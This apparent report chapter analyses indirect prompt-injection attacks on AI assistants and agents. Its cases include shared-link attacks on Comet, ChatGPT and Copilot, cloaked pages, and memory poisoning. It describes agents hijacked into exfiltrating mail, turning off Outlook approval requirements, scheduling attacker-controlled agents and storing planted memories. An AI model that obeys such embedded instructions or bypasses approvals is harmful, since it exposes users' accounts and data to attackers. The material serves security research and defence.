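The demonstration shows only one user's session, but it is fairly safe to infer that the same comment could have worked on any Comet user who was logged in to the same services and asked for a summary of the thread. The assistant looked up the victim's email address itself, so the attacker did not need to know it, and the thread's URL was the same for everyone. Few readers of a given thread might have met those conditions, though. Comet also read only part of a page, so it might have missed a comment far down a long thread. The stolen codes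 appeared in public, so other readers could have used them or warned others.

Chaikin and Sahib reported the flaw on July 25, 2025, and Perplexity made a first fix two days later. A retest on July 28 showed that the fix was incomplete. The flaw appeared to be fixed on August 13, and Brave published its findings on August 20. Further testing after that showed that Perplexity still had not fully dealt with this kind of attack, and Brave reported it again.

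Tenable got a similar result with ChatGPT by leaving comments on blogs its researchers had set up. They point out that an attacker could "spray" comments across popular blogs and news sites.

### Summaries: ChatGPhish

An attack can plant a false message in a summary without stealing anything itself. In *ChatGPhish*, published on May 29, 2026, researchers at the security firm Permiso added instructions to the end of a README, the introductory page of a software project. They opened the page in Firefox and asked ChatGPT to summarise it. ChatGPT produced a proper summary, then added a fake security alert styled as an account notification.

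The flaw was in how ChatGPT's website displayed the answer. According to Expert Insights' *ChatGPT Can Be Tricked Into Delivering Phishing Links From Any Web Page* (2026), the site trusted links and images from the summarised page, so it made the links clickable and loaded the images automatically. An attacker could also insert a QR code, which the victim would scan with a phone, bypassing any security software on the computer.

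eWeek's *‘ChatGPhish’ Attack Turns ChatGPT Summaries Into Phishing Lures* (2026) notes that the flaw does not compromise ChatGPT itself. The victim still has to believe the alert, follow the link and hand something over. ChatGPhish therefore easily meets the *same link* and *no knowledge* conditions of a shared-link attack, but it meets the *victim's session* condition only weakly. The session gives the attacker a trusted place to display a lie.

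That could still be very useful to an attacker. People have learned to distrust unexpected emails about their accounts, but an alert inside ChatGPT's own window looks as if it comes from OpenAI. The evidence that this works on ChatGPT is reasonably good, though partly second-hand. CloudEagle, a software vendor, reports in *ChatGPhish* (2026) that The Register reproduced the behaviour on the day of publication. However, a demonstration by researchers cannot show whether people fall for such an alert.

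Tenable had already done something similar, using a blog comment to make ChatGPT end a summary with a link to a malicious site.

### Agents that come across a page during a task

When users ask an agent to find and buy a pair of running shoes, they may never learn which pages it opened, unlike when they ask it to summarize a specific page.

Unit 42's *Fooling AI Agents*, a March 2026 report by the threat research team at Palo Alto Networks, describes live pages apparently written for AI agents. A product page for running shoes had text outside the visible area urging the agent to complete the purchase immediately. Another page was designed to make agents donate money through a payment link. Two more sites had instructions to send $5,000 to a particular account.

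An agent could obey the instructions only if it had a way to pay and permission to use it without asking. The pages are good evidence that somebody has thought of the attack, but they are not evidence that it has worked. Unit 42 does not report that any agent bought the shoes or sent the money.

### Link previews

When someone posts a link in a chat program, the program often fetches the page immediately, without anyone clicking the link, and displays a small card with a title, a description and a picture. The card's text usually comes from OpenGraph tags, which are metadata that site owners write for this purpose.

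When a chat app previews a link, it copies the page's description into the chat. Ordinary software doesn't follow instructions in that description, but an assistant might if it reads the chat, for instance to summarise what a user missed. This can happen even if nobody opens the link, because the description is part of the text the model receives.

Khodayari and colleagues found real prompts in OpenGraph tags and suggest that these could reach AI systems beyond the original page. They did not test this on a chat program. Only 221 of the roughly 15,400 prompts they found were in metadata, and some of those were in tags other than OpenGraph. Attacks through previews are therefore plausible but poorly documented.

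The more general claim that an attack may not need the user to do anything is better supported. Gavish (2026), writing for Google's security team in *Google Workspace’s continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections*, says that injection into an assistant with access to several data sources may be possible without direct input from the user.

### Pages found by search

ChatGPT can also come across a malicious page while answering an ordinary question. It sends queries to a search engine and receives a list of sites with short extracts. If the extracts are not enough to answer the question, it opens some of the sites.

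Tenable tested this with websites on very narrow topics. One had humorous information about the researchers' own team, which they called the LLM Ninjas. When they asked ChatGPT about the LLM Ninjas, it found the site, opened it and followed the instructions there, even though they had not clicked a link or named a site.

The same page could affect everyone who asks about its topic, so this counts as a shared-link attack even though a search engine, rather than a person, passes on the link. An attacker could choose a topic that interests the intended victims, such as a piece of specialist software or a political dispute.

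Tenable's experiment makes the attack look easier than it probably is, because no other site explained who the LLM Ninjas were. To reach people who ask about mortgages, an attacker would have to outrank banks and newspapers or get into the search results some other way. The experiment showed that ChatGPT would follow instructions on a page it had found, but not how hard it is to get a page on a popular subject into the search results.

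### Different pages for different readers

The researchers expected that a site containing only a prompt injection would be less likely to get into Bing's index. They solved this problem by cloaking, which means serving one version of a page to AI systems and another to people or scanners.

A program usually identifies itself in the headers it sends when requesting a page. Tenable recorded SearchGPT's headers and set up its site to include the malicious text only when a request matched them. Other visitors got a normal page about the team. Once OpenAI's crawler had picked up the altered version, a simple question was enough to trigger the attack.

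Search spammers have used cloaking for decades, and it requires no knowledge of AI. It undermines the most natural precaution, opening the link to check it, because an employee would see a harmless page. So would a security scanner whose headers didn't identify it as SearchGPT. A scanner could copy SearchGPT's headers, but an attacker might then use other clues, such as the network the request came from.

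An attacker can also delay the appearance of the malicious text. Unit 42 examined a page on which a script assembled the text inside the browser after a delay. A scanner that read only the page's original code would find the text in encoded form, and one that ran the script but stopped early would miss it. An assistant that downloads the code without running it also misses the text, so the trick is better suited to attacking assistants built into a browser, which read the page after the scripts have run.

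The simplest way to make a clean page malicious is to edit it after somebody has checked it, and anyone who can post a comment on the page can do this. Tenable noticed that ChatGPT kept a copy of a page it had opened and answered later questions about the same address without fetching it again. An assistant that does this could miss a new attack for a while, or keep an old one after the site's owner has deleted it.

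### Counting the prompts on the public web

In a paper submitted on April 29, 2026, Khodayari and colleagues made the most thorough attempt to measure how much text of this kind is already online. They searched 1.2 billion URLs on 24.8 million hosts, about half of the October 2025 edition of Common Crawl, a public archive of the web.

Researchers collected typical prompt-injection phrases from earlier research and reports of attacks, then varied the wording until they had 3,963 phrases. Simple matching found 27,860 candidates in Common Crawl. Many were false alarms, because tutorials and news articles about prompt injection quote the same phrases. Two reviewers grouped similar matches, labelled the groups, and checked unclear cases individually. They automatically accepted matches in headers, because such phrases have no ordinary reason to be there.

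The result was 12,075 prompts on 9,676 pages across 285 hosts. That is about 8 pages in every million and one host in 87,000.

The paper's headline figures are larger, at about 15,300 confirmed prompts on 11,700 pages. They include results from Censys and Shodan, two search engines that scan the internet for connected machines. The researchers searched both engines directly for the suspicious phrases, so these results add examples but cannot be used to calculate a rate. They also supply most of the 2,042 hosts in the combined total, which affects how widespread the practice appears.

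#### Where the text was

About 70% of the prompts were in parts of a page that browsers never display. Headers held 7,887 prompts, roughly half of the total, and most of these were in non-standard headers such as `X-AI`. Structured data, which describes a page to search engines, held another 1,996.

Another 4,608 prompts were in the body of a page. When the researchers reopened those pages in January 2026, 59% of the prompts were hidden, 5% were visible and 34% were missing. A prompt could be missing because the owner had edited the page or because the site was serving different content to automated browsers (cloaking), so the researchers also reloaded the pages in a normal browser window and checked them by hand.

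The test for "hidden" was broad. It included text with a contrast below 4.5 to 1 against its background, a threshold from accessibility guidelines, though people with good eyesight can often read text somewhat below that. It also included text outside the visible part of the window. Some of the prompts counted as hidden may therefore have been readable. This does not affect the 70% that are visible only in the code or the server's response.

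#### Who wrote it, and why

The researchers sorted the prompts into 363 templates, 54 of which account for 95% of all cases. The most common, an order to drop the current task and return random numbers, appears 3,504 times on 373 hosts. A template can be common without having spread from host to host. Several of the ten most common occur on a single host, where one owner has put the same text on hundreds of pages.

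Website owners wrote about 81% of the prompts in Common Crawl. Another 18% were in material that outsiders supplied to a platform, such as job advertisements. Less than 2% (220 prompts) were in comments and other user posts, as in the Comet demonstration.

The table shows the purposes the researchers inferred for the prompts from all three sources. A prompt can have more than one purpose, so the numbers add up to more than the total.

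| Purpose | Prompts | Hosts | Typical request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disrupt the AI system | 8,894 | 1,864 | Produce random or endless text |
| Protect data | 4,093 | 1,795 | Do not reuse personal details or train on this text |
| Detect AI bots | 3,096 | 245 | Include a telltale word in a form or reply |
| Unclear | 2,632 | 121 | Abandon the current task, for no evident reason |
| Improve a reputation | 1,521 | 139 | Praise a product or treat the page as the authority |
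| Steal data | 13 | 10 | Reveal hidden instructions or secrets |

Khodayari and colleagues class disruption as offensive, but much of it looks more like self-defence, since its main targets are programs that copy websites in bulk. A site owner who makes such a program output random numbers is trying to spoil the data collection, and a person who asks for a summary of the page is at most an accidental victim.

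Almost none of the prompts attempt theft, the purpose closest to the attacks in this section. Of the 13 that do, nine ask for the system's hidden instructions and only four ask for secrets. Attempts to improve a reputation are more common and could mislead a user, but they take nothing from the user's accounts.

These figures are a lower limit. The search used known English phrases, so it would have missed unusual wording, other languages and text inside pictures. Common Crawl contains little from social media or from pages behind a login, and it would not have captured malicious content that a page showed only to a particular assistant, as Tenable's did. Serious attackers also have the most reason to hide from an archive, so the number of serious attacks is much less certain than the number of crude ones.

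The researchers also checked older copies of the pages in the Internet Archive. Of the pages with a copy from a year earlier, 66% already contained a prompt, so many of the prompts are old. This figure does not measure how long a prompt typically lasts, because the sample excludes any that appeared and vanished before October 2025.

### What Google and Unit 42 saw

Google searched several monthly editions of Common Crawl for instructions aimed at AI systems and published its findings in April 2026. It looked for known phrases, used its Gemini model to classify whether each passage was out of place in its document, and then had people review the results. It found pranks, attempts to promote businesses, and text meant to keep AI agents away. Text on one site was meant to send agents to a page that never finished loading.

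Google saw only a few attempts to steal data, and these were unsophisticated. It found no significant use of the more advanced methods that researchers had published in 2025. The count by Khodayari and colleagues agrees well with this, but the agreement is less convincing because both teams used the same archive.

Google reports that the number of malicious prompts rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. It gives no totals, so nobody outside the company can tell whether that means dozens more or thousands more. The rise also covers only three months, so it is weak evidence of a lasting trend, though it is a reason to repeat the count.

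Unit 42 examined records from its company's security products and concluded, more alarmingly, that attackers were already using the technique in earnest. Its best example is a page selling military-style glasses with a fake discount and invented customer comments. The page contained 24 attempts to make an AI system approve it as an advertisement, hidden in several ways in case one failed. It was apparently aimed at an advertising platform's review system rather than a person using an assistant.

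Much of the disagreement between Unit 42 and Google is about labels. Unit 42 grades a prompt by what would happen if it worked, so it rates an order to delete a database as critical even on an obscure website, where the order has little chance of reaching a database. Google found similar orders to delete files but thought they were unlikely to succeed, and it mostly saw individual site owners running experiments or playing pranks.

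The two sources also differ on how often the instructions are visible. Unit 42 classed 37.8% of its cases as plainly visible text, often in a footer that few people read, compared with the 5% that Khodayari and colleagues found in the bodies of pages. Neither figure describes the whole web. A security company's records probably contain more scam pages than a general archive does, and the academic study's strict definition of "visible" would widen the gap.

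Google and the security firm Forcepoint reported in the same week that they had found real examples of web pages with hidden instructions, according to Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild*.

### How often the text works

Khodayari and colleagues tested whether models follow hidden prompts, using 100 different prompts from their collection, each on its original page. They asked 13 models to summarize every page in each of the four forms, for a total of 5,200 attempts. They then read each answer to see whether the model had followed the hidden instruction.

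The assistant followed the hidden instructions in 81 cases, or 1.6%. The rate varied widely with the form of the page, from 3.9% for plain text to 1.1% for both HTML and snapshots and 0.2% for raw responses. Small models given plain text were the most vulnerable, at 8%. Commercial models such as GPT followed the instructions in 0.6% of attempts across all four forms.

Models failed to answer in about a fifth of the attempts with HTML and a quarter of those with raw responses because the input was too long. These failures account for many of the low rates for those two formats, so those rates are not evidence that the models resisted the attack. Converting a page to plain text also removes headers and comments. If some of the 100 prompts were in those places, the models never received them as plain text, and the rate for the prompts they did receive was higher than 3.9%.

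Commercial models pointed out the injected text in 25% of their attempts, more often than any other group. But in six cases across the whole test, a model identified the text as an injection and obeyed it anyway, for example, warning the user about the page and then switching to German as instructed.

Multiplying the 1.6% by the share of pages that contain a prompt does not give a user's risk. An abandoned blog counts as much in the archive as a major newspaper's front page, but people and their assistants visit some pages far more than others. Prompts were rarer on the 10,000 most popular sites. In the test, each distinct prompt also had equal weight, regardless of how many pages it appeared on.

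The 1.6% figure also doesn't apply to a skilled attacker. Most of the prompts in the sample were crude, and their writers probably weren't targeting a particular assistant. In the Comet and ChatGPT attacks, researchers studied one product and adjusted their text to it. The models in the test also had no tools or access to anyone's accounts, so the successful prompts only altered summaries.

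## How one opened link affects later sessions

A misleading summary does little further harm once the user closes it, but some effects of a link last longer. A task can keep running after the user closes the tab, though it usually ends by itself. An assistant can save the attacker's text in persistent memory, where it stays until somebody deletes it. A link can also make a lasting change to the account, such as adding a scheduled agent that runs even if the user never opens the assistant again.

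### Tasks that continue after the tab closes

Closing a tab stops the code in the browser but not the work an assistant is doing on its provider's servers. The exchange in Reprompt, an attack on Copilot that Varonis demonstrated, could therefore continue after the user closed the tab. So could CoSnitch, another attack on Copilot, which could also search connected services.

Varonis says closing the tab would not have stopped either attack, though it advises users to close the session and report it if Copilot behaves oddly.

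### How outside text becomes a memory

*Hidden in Memory* (Pulipaka, Hlebik et al., 2026) describes how assistants save and retrieve memories. In ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, the model selects what to save and calls a memory tool, much as it would call a search tool. Other systems, such as the open-source Mem0, use a separate program that reads the conversation and selects what to save. That program can run after the conversation, when a check on the conversation itself can no longer help.

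A stored entry is typically a short statement about the user, such as a preference for a certain brand of drink. Systems differ in how they read entries back:

- ChatGPT gives the model every stored memory.
- Some systems search for the entries closest in meaning to the user's request.
- Others have a second model pick the relevant entries.

With the last two methods, an entry about travel is likely to reach the model only when the user asks about something like travel.

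The researchers write the first session as M′ = M ∪ W(U, M), where M is the memory before the session and M′ is the memory after it. U is everything the assistant received, including the user's question and any attached page, and W is whatever writes the memories. In a later session, the user sends a new request U′, and the reply is G(U′, R(U′, M′)), where R selects memories and G writes the answer. The original page is not a direct input to this formula.

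When an assistant writes text from a web page to memory, that text comes to count as the user's own preference. The assistant has a chance to treat the text as a stranger's words while reading the page, but once saved, it is a statement about the user, stored alongside things the user really said. A later session cannot tell them apart unless the system also saved where the statement came from.

TechRadar's *Experts find AI agents can be tricked into 'remembering' fake facts* describes a scenario that Forcepoint made up to explain the threat. An assistant reads a page about travel disruption that contains a hidden paragraph naming a company as the official provider for emergency bookings. The assistant saves this as a useful fact. A month later the user's flight is cancelled, and the assistant recommends the company. Researchers have demonstrated each step in this scenario.

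### CoSnitch

Varonis' *CoSnitch* (2026) describes an attack on Copilot Personal that could steal data immediately, along with a way to plant text in Copilot's memory. Varonis reported the flaws to Microsoft in December 2025, and Microsoft released patches on August 18, 2026. Varonis has seen no evidence that anyone exploited the flaws.

The researchers discovered the automatic-execution flaw by questioning Copilot. They asked how to run a prompt without any action by the user, and Copilot replied that this was impossible. They kept asking why, phrasing each question as a natural follow-up. While explaining one refusal, Copilot revealed an undocumented URL parameter and the protections that were supposed to have disabled it. When the researchers built a link with that parameter, the prompt ran as soon as the page loaded.

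**Reading through connectors.** The prompt in the link had the same access as the user, so Copilot could search Gmail, Google Drive, a calendar or OneDrive if the user had connected them. In one test it retrieved the full text of an email that contained a password. Varonis got the data out by having Copilot summarise a page on the researchers' server, with the data included in the page's address. Gmail worked as intended, and the user had given Copilot permission to read the mail.

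Varonis showed that an attacker could write to Copilot's memory without a pre-filled link. It put hidden instructions on a web page, and when the victim asked Copilot to summarise the page, Copilot saved the attacker's text to memory and returned a normal-looking summary. In another example, Varonis planted a claim that a known software vulnerability posed no risk. An employee who later asked Copilot about that vulnerability might have decided not to install the patch.

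Varonis's description of CoSnitch as "three vulnerabilities, one click" fits the data theft better than the memory attack, in which the victim typed a request. An attacker could probably have combined the two, because a pre-filled prompt can ask Copilot to summarise a page. Varonis lists writing to memory among the things an automatic prompt could do, but its tests of automatic prompts concentrated on stealing data.

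#### Does a pre-filled prompt run by itself?

Varonis's accounts of Reprompt and CoSnitch differ on whether the `q` parameter alone could make Copilot Personal run a prompt. In the Reprompt account, `q` was enough to run the prompt immediately. In the CoSnitch account, `q` only filled in the text box, and the link also needed the undocumented parameter to run the prompt. Varonis does not explain the difference.

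One possible explanation is that Microsoft changed how `q` worked when it fixed Reprompt. TechRepublic's *How ‘Reprompt’ Attack Let Hackers Steal Data From Microsoft Copilot* (2026) dates that patch to January 2026, and Varonis published its CoSnitch account in August. But Varonis had reported CoSnitch in December, before the patch. If `q` still ran prompts by itself then, the researchers would not have needed the other parameter. Microsoft may have introduced the change gradually, or Varonis may have updated its description before publishing. The public accounts leave this unresolved, but in each of them, one click on a suitable link could run the attacker's prompt.

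#### Why a new password does not help

The planted text is already in the victim's account, so the attacker does not need to log in. If the victim changes the password and logs out on every device, Copilot still loads the same memories at the next login. Setting up the device again does not help either, because the memories are stored in the account.

Copilot's memories had no expiry date, so Varonis calls the planted text permanent, although the user could delete it in the settings. But a user who doesn't know the entry exists has no reason to look for it, and the usual steps for recovering a hacked account don't remove it. Fixing the flaw stops attackers from planting new entries this way but doesn't necessarily remove old ones, and Varonis mentions no clean-up by Microsoft.

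### Rehberger's ChatGPT memory attack

OpenAI introduced ChatGPT's memory in February 2024 and extended it to free and most paid accounts that September, according to The Hacker News' *Spyware via Memory Function* (2024). By then, security researcher Johann Rehberger had shown that a website could write to the memory.

In May 2024, Rehberger reported to OpenAI that prompt injection could plant false memories in ChatGPT. OpenAI closed the report, classing it as a model safety issue and not a security concern. In June he sent a more serious demonstration, described in Embrace The Red's *Spyware Injection Into Your ChatGPT's Long-Term Memory (SpAIware)*. A user of ChatGPT's Mac app opened a web page through the assistant, and the page's instructions were saved to memory. ChatGPT then added an invisible image to its answers in every new conversation. The request for that image sent the user's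 messages and ChatGPT's replies to Rehberger's server.

OpenAI had introduced a check against such images in December 2023, but only on the ChatGPT website. The check ran in the client software, so each new app needed its own copy, and the Mac and Android apps came out without one. In September 2024 OpenAI fixed the Mac app. This stopped the data from leaving that way, but websites could still write to memory, as Rehberger pointed out at the time.

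OpenAI later restricted what planted memories could do. By autumn 2025, ChatGPT could not use memory in a chat after using a connector, or open an attacker's URL stored in memory. The security firm Radware's *ZombieAgent* got around these limits, partly by having ChatGPT read its memory before using a connector. OpenAI fixed this on December 16, 2025. However, SecurityWeek reports that Tenable's researchers, in their HackedGPT work, could still add memories to ChatGPT by prompt injection more than a year after Rehberger's demonstration.

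### A link that left an agent behind

Text planted in memory takes effect only when the user starts a conversation and the model acts on the text. In July 2026, Zenity Labs described a ChatGPT link that could set up an agent to work for the attacker without the user's involvement.

The link opened the builder for Workspace Agents, which are agents that companies can connect to mail, chat and file storage and run on a schedule. Normally a user describes the agent, reviews its settings, chooses which actions need approval and publishes it. Zenity found that the builder accepted a prompt in its URL and submitted it when the page loaded. The researchers' prompt made the builder do the following:

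1. It created an agent and attached services that the victim had already connected to ChatGPT.
2. It turned off the requirement to approve actions in Outlook.
3. It set up several hourly schedules at different minutes, so that the agent ran every five minutes.
4. It published the agent and started a preview, which was meant for testing but acted on the victim's real accounts.

On each run, the agent looked for emails from the attacker, carried out the instructions in them and sent back the results. The attacker could therefore send new tasks long after the click. In Zenity Labs' tests, the agent mapped the company's staff and projects, found passwords in Slack messages, and collected a merger document and a list of employees' pay. It also used the victim's Teams account to send colleagues a link to a fake login page.

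OpenAI's security overview for Workspace Agents states that actions that change something need human approval by default, though an agent's author can alter this. That makes sense if the author is an employee. In this attack, the attacker's link supplied the author's instructions, so the attacker could turn off the approval requirement meant to stop the attack.

The attack worked only if the victim was logged in, had access to Workspace Agents and had already connected at least one service. Adding a new connector would also have been a lasting change, but Zenity left that out of the prompt because it would have opened a permission screen and might have alerted the victim.

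Zenity reported the flaw on June 4, 2026, and OpenAI fixed it four days later. *Experts warn ChatGPT's Workspace Agent Builder can be hijacked* (Fadilpašić, 2026) reports that OpenAI removed the URL parameter and that there was no sign of abuse. Removing the parameter would prevent new malicious agents but would not by itself delete existing ones.

### How often memory poisoning works in experiments

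A poisoned memory affects later sessions only if the assistant stores it, recalls it and acts on it. If an experiment reports only a single success rate, readers may not be able to tell which step failed, so the most useful experiments measure each step separately.

#### Documents read by an assistant

Pulipaka and colleagues tested six models in May 2026. They paired real documents, such as news articles and legal filings, with memories that an attacker might want to plant. Of the 700 pairs, 500 concerned the user's preferences or beliefs, and 200 concerned actions such as how to handle files. The researchers used another model to refine the attack text over many rounds, producing a reusable template that an attacker could use without knowing what was in the user's memory.

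The table gives results for models that write their own memories. The last two columns cover later requests on a related topic and count only cases where the model had already received the poisoned memory.

| Model | Preference stored | Action stored | Preference used | Action used |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 99.4% | 97.0% | 42% | 83% |
| GPT-5.5 | 99.8% | 91.5% | 54% | 79% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 64.2% | 6.5% | 69% | 60% |
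| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.6% | 67.0% | 83% | 89% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 95.0% | 81.0% | 78% | 82% |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 96.2% | 88.5% | 85% | 80% |

How often a model stored false memories did not predict how often it used them. The two GPT models stored almost every false preference but were the least likely to use one. Claude rarely stored an instruction about actions, but it usually followed one that was already in its memory. Storage also depended on the product around the model, including how that product presented documents and described the memory tool. GPT-5.5, for example, stored fewer false memories when the researchers ran it in a setup modelled on Claude's or Gemini's.

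The attacker's effort also mattered. A simpler attack from earlier research, which placed the false memory in a fake user review, succeeded less than 5% of the time on the GPT models but still 79% of the time on DeepSeek.

When a second model chose which memories to use, it picked the poisoned one for 90% to 98% of related requests and 3% to 18% of unrelated ones. Those figures do not apply to ChatGPT, which gives the model every memory, but the model may still not use an irrelevant one. On unrelated requests, models that had received a false preference used it at most 6% of the time, and those that had received a false instruction about actions used it at most 17% of the time.

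Measured from reading the document to acting on the memory, the attack succeeded in 41% to 74% of related conversations about preferences and 3% to 66% for actions, depending on the model. For unrelated requests, it succeeded 5% of the time or less. An attacker who wants to reach many people therefore has good reason to choose a subject that most of them will eventually ask about, such as shopping or travel.

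The researchers also tried 25 attacks on each of three live websites. ChatGPT and Claude each stored the false memory in 24 cases, and Kimi did so in 22. These results confirm that the problem exists in real products, but they are not typical success rates, because the researchers chose attacks that had already worked in the main experiment.

#### Agents that keep working

In *MemoryDojo*, Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues (2026) followed agents through a series of tasks in banking, travel, Slack and office work. They added a malicious instruction to one tool result in the first task and did not intervene again. They repeated this with five memory systems, using GPT-5.6 Luna as the model.

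With unrefined attack text, the memory systems stored at least part of the instruction in 61% to 99% of runs. They recalled it in 33% to 90% of later tasks, but the agent carried it out in only 8% to 21% of those tasks. After the researchers refined the text for each memory system, the agent carried out the instruction in 9% to 46% of later tasks.

These agents began with empty memories, which makes the attack easier. In a harder test, the researchers first filled the memory with about 50 harmless conversations and mixed the four kinds of work. Recall fell to between 5% and 44% of later tasks, and the agent carried out the instruction in at most 5% of them, and never with one system, Letta. But because each run included multiple tasks, the agent using another system, Memora, carried out the instruction at least once in 45% of runs.

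Yang and colleagues also found that poisoned memories can multiply. When an agent recalls a malicious instruction and acts on it, the memory system may save a record of that work that includes the instruction. In the tests with unrefined text, 18% to 40% of the tasks in which the agent recalled the instruction involved one of these later copies. A user who finds and deletes the original entry may therefore miss the copies.

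#### How much a fuller memory helps

Several other experiments suggest that existing memories make poisoning harder, but the size of the effect varies. *MemPoison* (2026) increased stored records from 50 to 500 in two memory systems. Its measure of corrupted behaviour fell by 11 to 25 percentage points but remained at about 39% to 44%. The measure was about 21% with a different way of searching the memory.

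The best-known earlier result is MINJA, an attack presented at NeurIPS 2025. TechRadar reports that it got text into memory more than 95% of the time and succeeded overall more than 70% of the time, though under idealised conditions. *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents* (2026) tested a similar attack on an agent whose memory already held six correct entries. The attack succeeded most often when the agent recalled ten memories at a time, with rates of 38% for GPT-4o-mini and about 27% for a small Llama model. When the agent recalled three, the rates were 6% and zero.

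In these last two attacks, the attacker plants memories by asking the agent questions. This method fits an agent with memory shared by many people, such as one in a hospital, better than a personal assistant that reads a malicious page. The results are therefore useful evidence about competition between memories, but less useful evidence about links.

*When Claws Remember but Do Not Tell* (2026) also measures whether the user could see that the agent had saved something. It tested personal agents that read a malicious email and found that silent storage worked to some extent on every model and agent framework it tried.

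### Do attackers use it?

David Kasabji, head of threat intelligence at the IT company Conscia, thinks attackers do not yet use memory poisoning widely. In IT Pro's *What is memory poisoning and who is at risk?*, he says most demonstrations still come from security researchers, which gives companies time to prepare. He expects attackers to adopt it later as a quiet way to keep their influence over an assistant.

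The public record supports him so far. The closest thing to widespread use is the commercial "Summarize with AI" buttons that Microsoft has studied. The lack of known thefts is weaker evidence than it would be for ordinary malware, because a poisoned memory leaves no suspicious program on the victim's computer and may do nothing for weeks. If an assistant gives bad advice a month after reading a page, the user will probably assume it made an ordinary mistake.

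Attackers may also have little need to plant memories yet. A link that can copy a mailbox in one click gives a thief what he wants immediately, and planting a memory adds several chances to fail. Planted memories are more useful to someone who wants to influence a later decision, such as which supplier a company pays or which product a customer buys.

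## Why the same link works on many users

One crafted link can affect many people because their assistants are so alike. The argument for this has five premises:

1. Many people use the same model through the same interface.
2. One text can work on all of them even though they ask for different things.
3. Each victim's own login supplies the access.
4. Another victim costs the attacker almost nothing.
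5. The attacker can test the link before sending it.

Anthropic makes a similar argument in its July 2026 system card (a report on a new model's safety tests) for Claude Opus 5. The company warns that one malicious text on a public page can compromise any agent that reads it, so the attacker doesn't have to target a particular user or system. Each premise has exceptions, though, and some greatly reduce the number of victims.

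### The same model and interface

Everyone who clicks a link to Copilot reaches the same website, which handles the link the same way and passes the prompt to much the same model. An attacker who finds a flaw there can use it against all of Copilot's users.

The best objection is that sessions differ more than this suggests, because people have different stored memories, custom instructions and settings. A single setting can matter a lot. Many models can "think", or write out their reasoning before they act. When Anthropic attacked Claude Opus 4.8 in coding tasks, 7.0% of attempts succeeded with thinking on and 17.4% with it off. The effect was reversed in a browser, where 31.5% succeeded with thinking on and 17.8% with it off. A link that worked well on the attacker's own account could therefore do much better or worse on someone else's.

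Model updates are another problem for the attacker, because a text that took weeks to perfect may soon be sent to a model it was not written for. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 came out on September 22, about two months after the one for Opus 5. By November 10 the company had also released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026).

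The best evidence on whether a text that hijacks one model also works on others comes from a public competition run by Gray Swan, a firm that tests AI systems for weaknesses. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) report in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* that 464 people made about 272,000 attempts to hijack 13 models. The 41 scenarios included an assistant checking email and a coding agent fixing a bug. In most of them, an attack counted as successful only if the model took the harmful action and its final answer gave the user no sign of it.

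The researchers then reran 2,679 of the successful attacks on all 13 models and two others. The 44 attacks that had worked on Claude Opus 4.5, the most resistant model, succeeded between 44% and 81% of the time on each of the other models. None of the attacks that had worked on Qwen3 VL, one of the weaker models, succeeded on Opus 4.5.

*It's a TRAP! Task-Redirecting Agent Persuasion Benchmark for Web Agents* (2025) found the same asymmetry in agents that use websites. An attack that succeeded against GPT-5 on a given task also succeeded against another model 82.5% of the time on average. For attacks that succeeded against DeepSeek-R1, a less robust model, the average was 39.1%.

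An update that makes a model more resistant is therefore likely to stop many existing attacks, but the few that beat the strongest models may keep working. The competition results may overstate this somewhat, because participants could take an idea that worked on one model and adapt it to another.

### Different requests

The attacker writes the request in a pre-filled link, so it is the same for everyone. If the attacker uses a malicious page instead, users write their own requests, and the attacker's text on the page has to work whether a user asks for a summary or asks what the product costs.

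In *Manipulating LLM Web Agents with Indirect Prompt Injection Attack*, Johnson, Pham and Le (2025) tested whether one string of text could manipulate a web agent across many user requests. They used a search algorithm to find strings that would make the agent take one particular action, such as clicking an advertisement. The agent ran on Llama-3.1-8B, a small model that anyone can download and inspect. For each of five real websites, the researchers tuned one string on 25 user requests, then tested it on 200. The least successful string still produced the attacker's action for 83% of the requests. A string was more likely to fail when the request had one obvious answer, such as clicking a named logo.

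The strings worked much less well on other websites and models. One string tuned on eight login pages stole both the username and the password on only three of eleven new pages. Strings tuned for Llama-3.1 failed on two other models. But everyone who opens a shared link sees the same page, so the string has to work for different requests but not on different websites.

This experiment shows that an attack can in principle work even when users' requests differ. It is weaker evidence about current products because the model was small and the search required access to the model's internals, which the makers of ChatGPT and Claude do not release for their own models.

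The competition provides some evidence on larger models. Dziemian and colleagues found a group of 63 successful attacks that were almost identical, some differing by only a few words. Together, these attacks worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models. Participants could adjust the wording to each scenario, whereas the text behind a shared link has to work unchanged. But each scenario required a different harmful action, and a link's author would have less to adjust because they want the same action every time.

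### Access through the victim's login

A shared link can work on many users because each victim has already logged in. Its instructions can be as general as "search the mail", since the assistant searches the mail of whoever opened the link. An attacker with a list of stolen passwords has to use them one by one, and each login may trigger a security check.

However, victims' access varies. A link can't steal mail through an assistant that has no mail account connected, and Zenity's Workspace Agents link worked only on users who had already connected a service. Some products also ask for approval before they send anything. An attacker can partly get around the differences in access by asking for whatever the assistant can find, but the number of victims still depends on how many people have something worth taking.

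### The cost of another victim

The attacker has to find the flaw and write the text only once. After that, they only need to get the link to each new victim.

Each extra victim adds to the attacker's risk of exposure, because that person might notice something and report it. Suppose one exposed user in a thousand does so, independently of the others. With 100 exposed users, there is a 90% chance that nobody reports the attack. With 10,000, the chance is about 1 in 22,000. An attacker who wants to stay hidden may therefore prefer a small campaign, even though a large one takes hardly any more effort.

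A report matters so much because one fix on the provider's servers can end the attack for everyone, as Microsoft's did for SearchLeak. A flaw in software that people install themselves can remain useful to attackers for years on computers that nobody updates. Central fixes are the strongest objection to the argument for scale, but an attack can still reach many people before the provider notices it. The fix for ChatGPT's pre-filled links took 87 days.

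### Testing the link first

Testing helps attackers a great deal. *IterInject* (2026) tried an automated attacker, which rewrote its text after each failure, on 248 cases for each of four models. The first drafts succeeded in between one and eight cases, depending on the model. After a few rounds of rewriting, the attacker had succeeded in between 86 and 237. A case counted as a success as soon as any version worked, so these results don't show how reliably the same text would work again.

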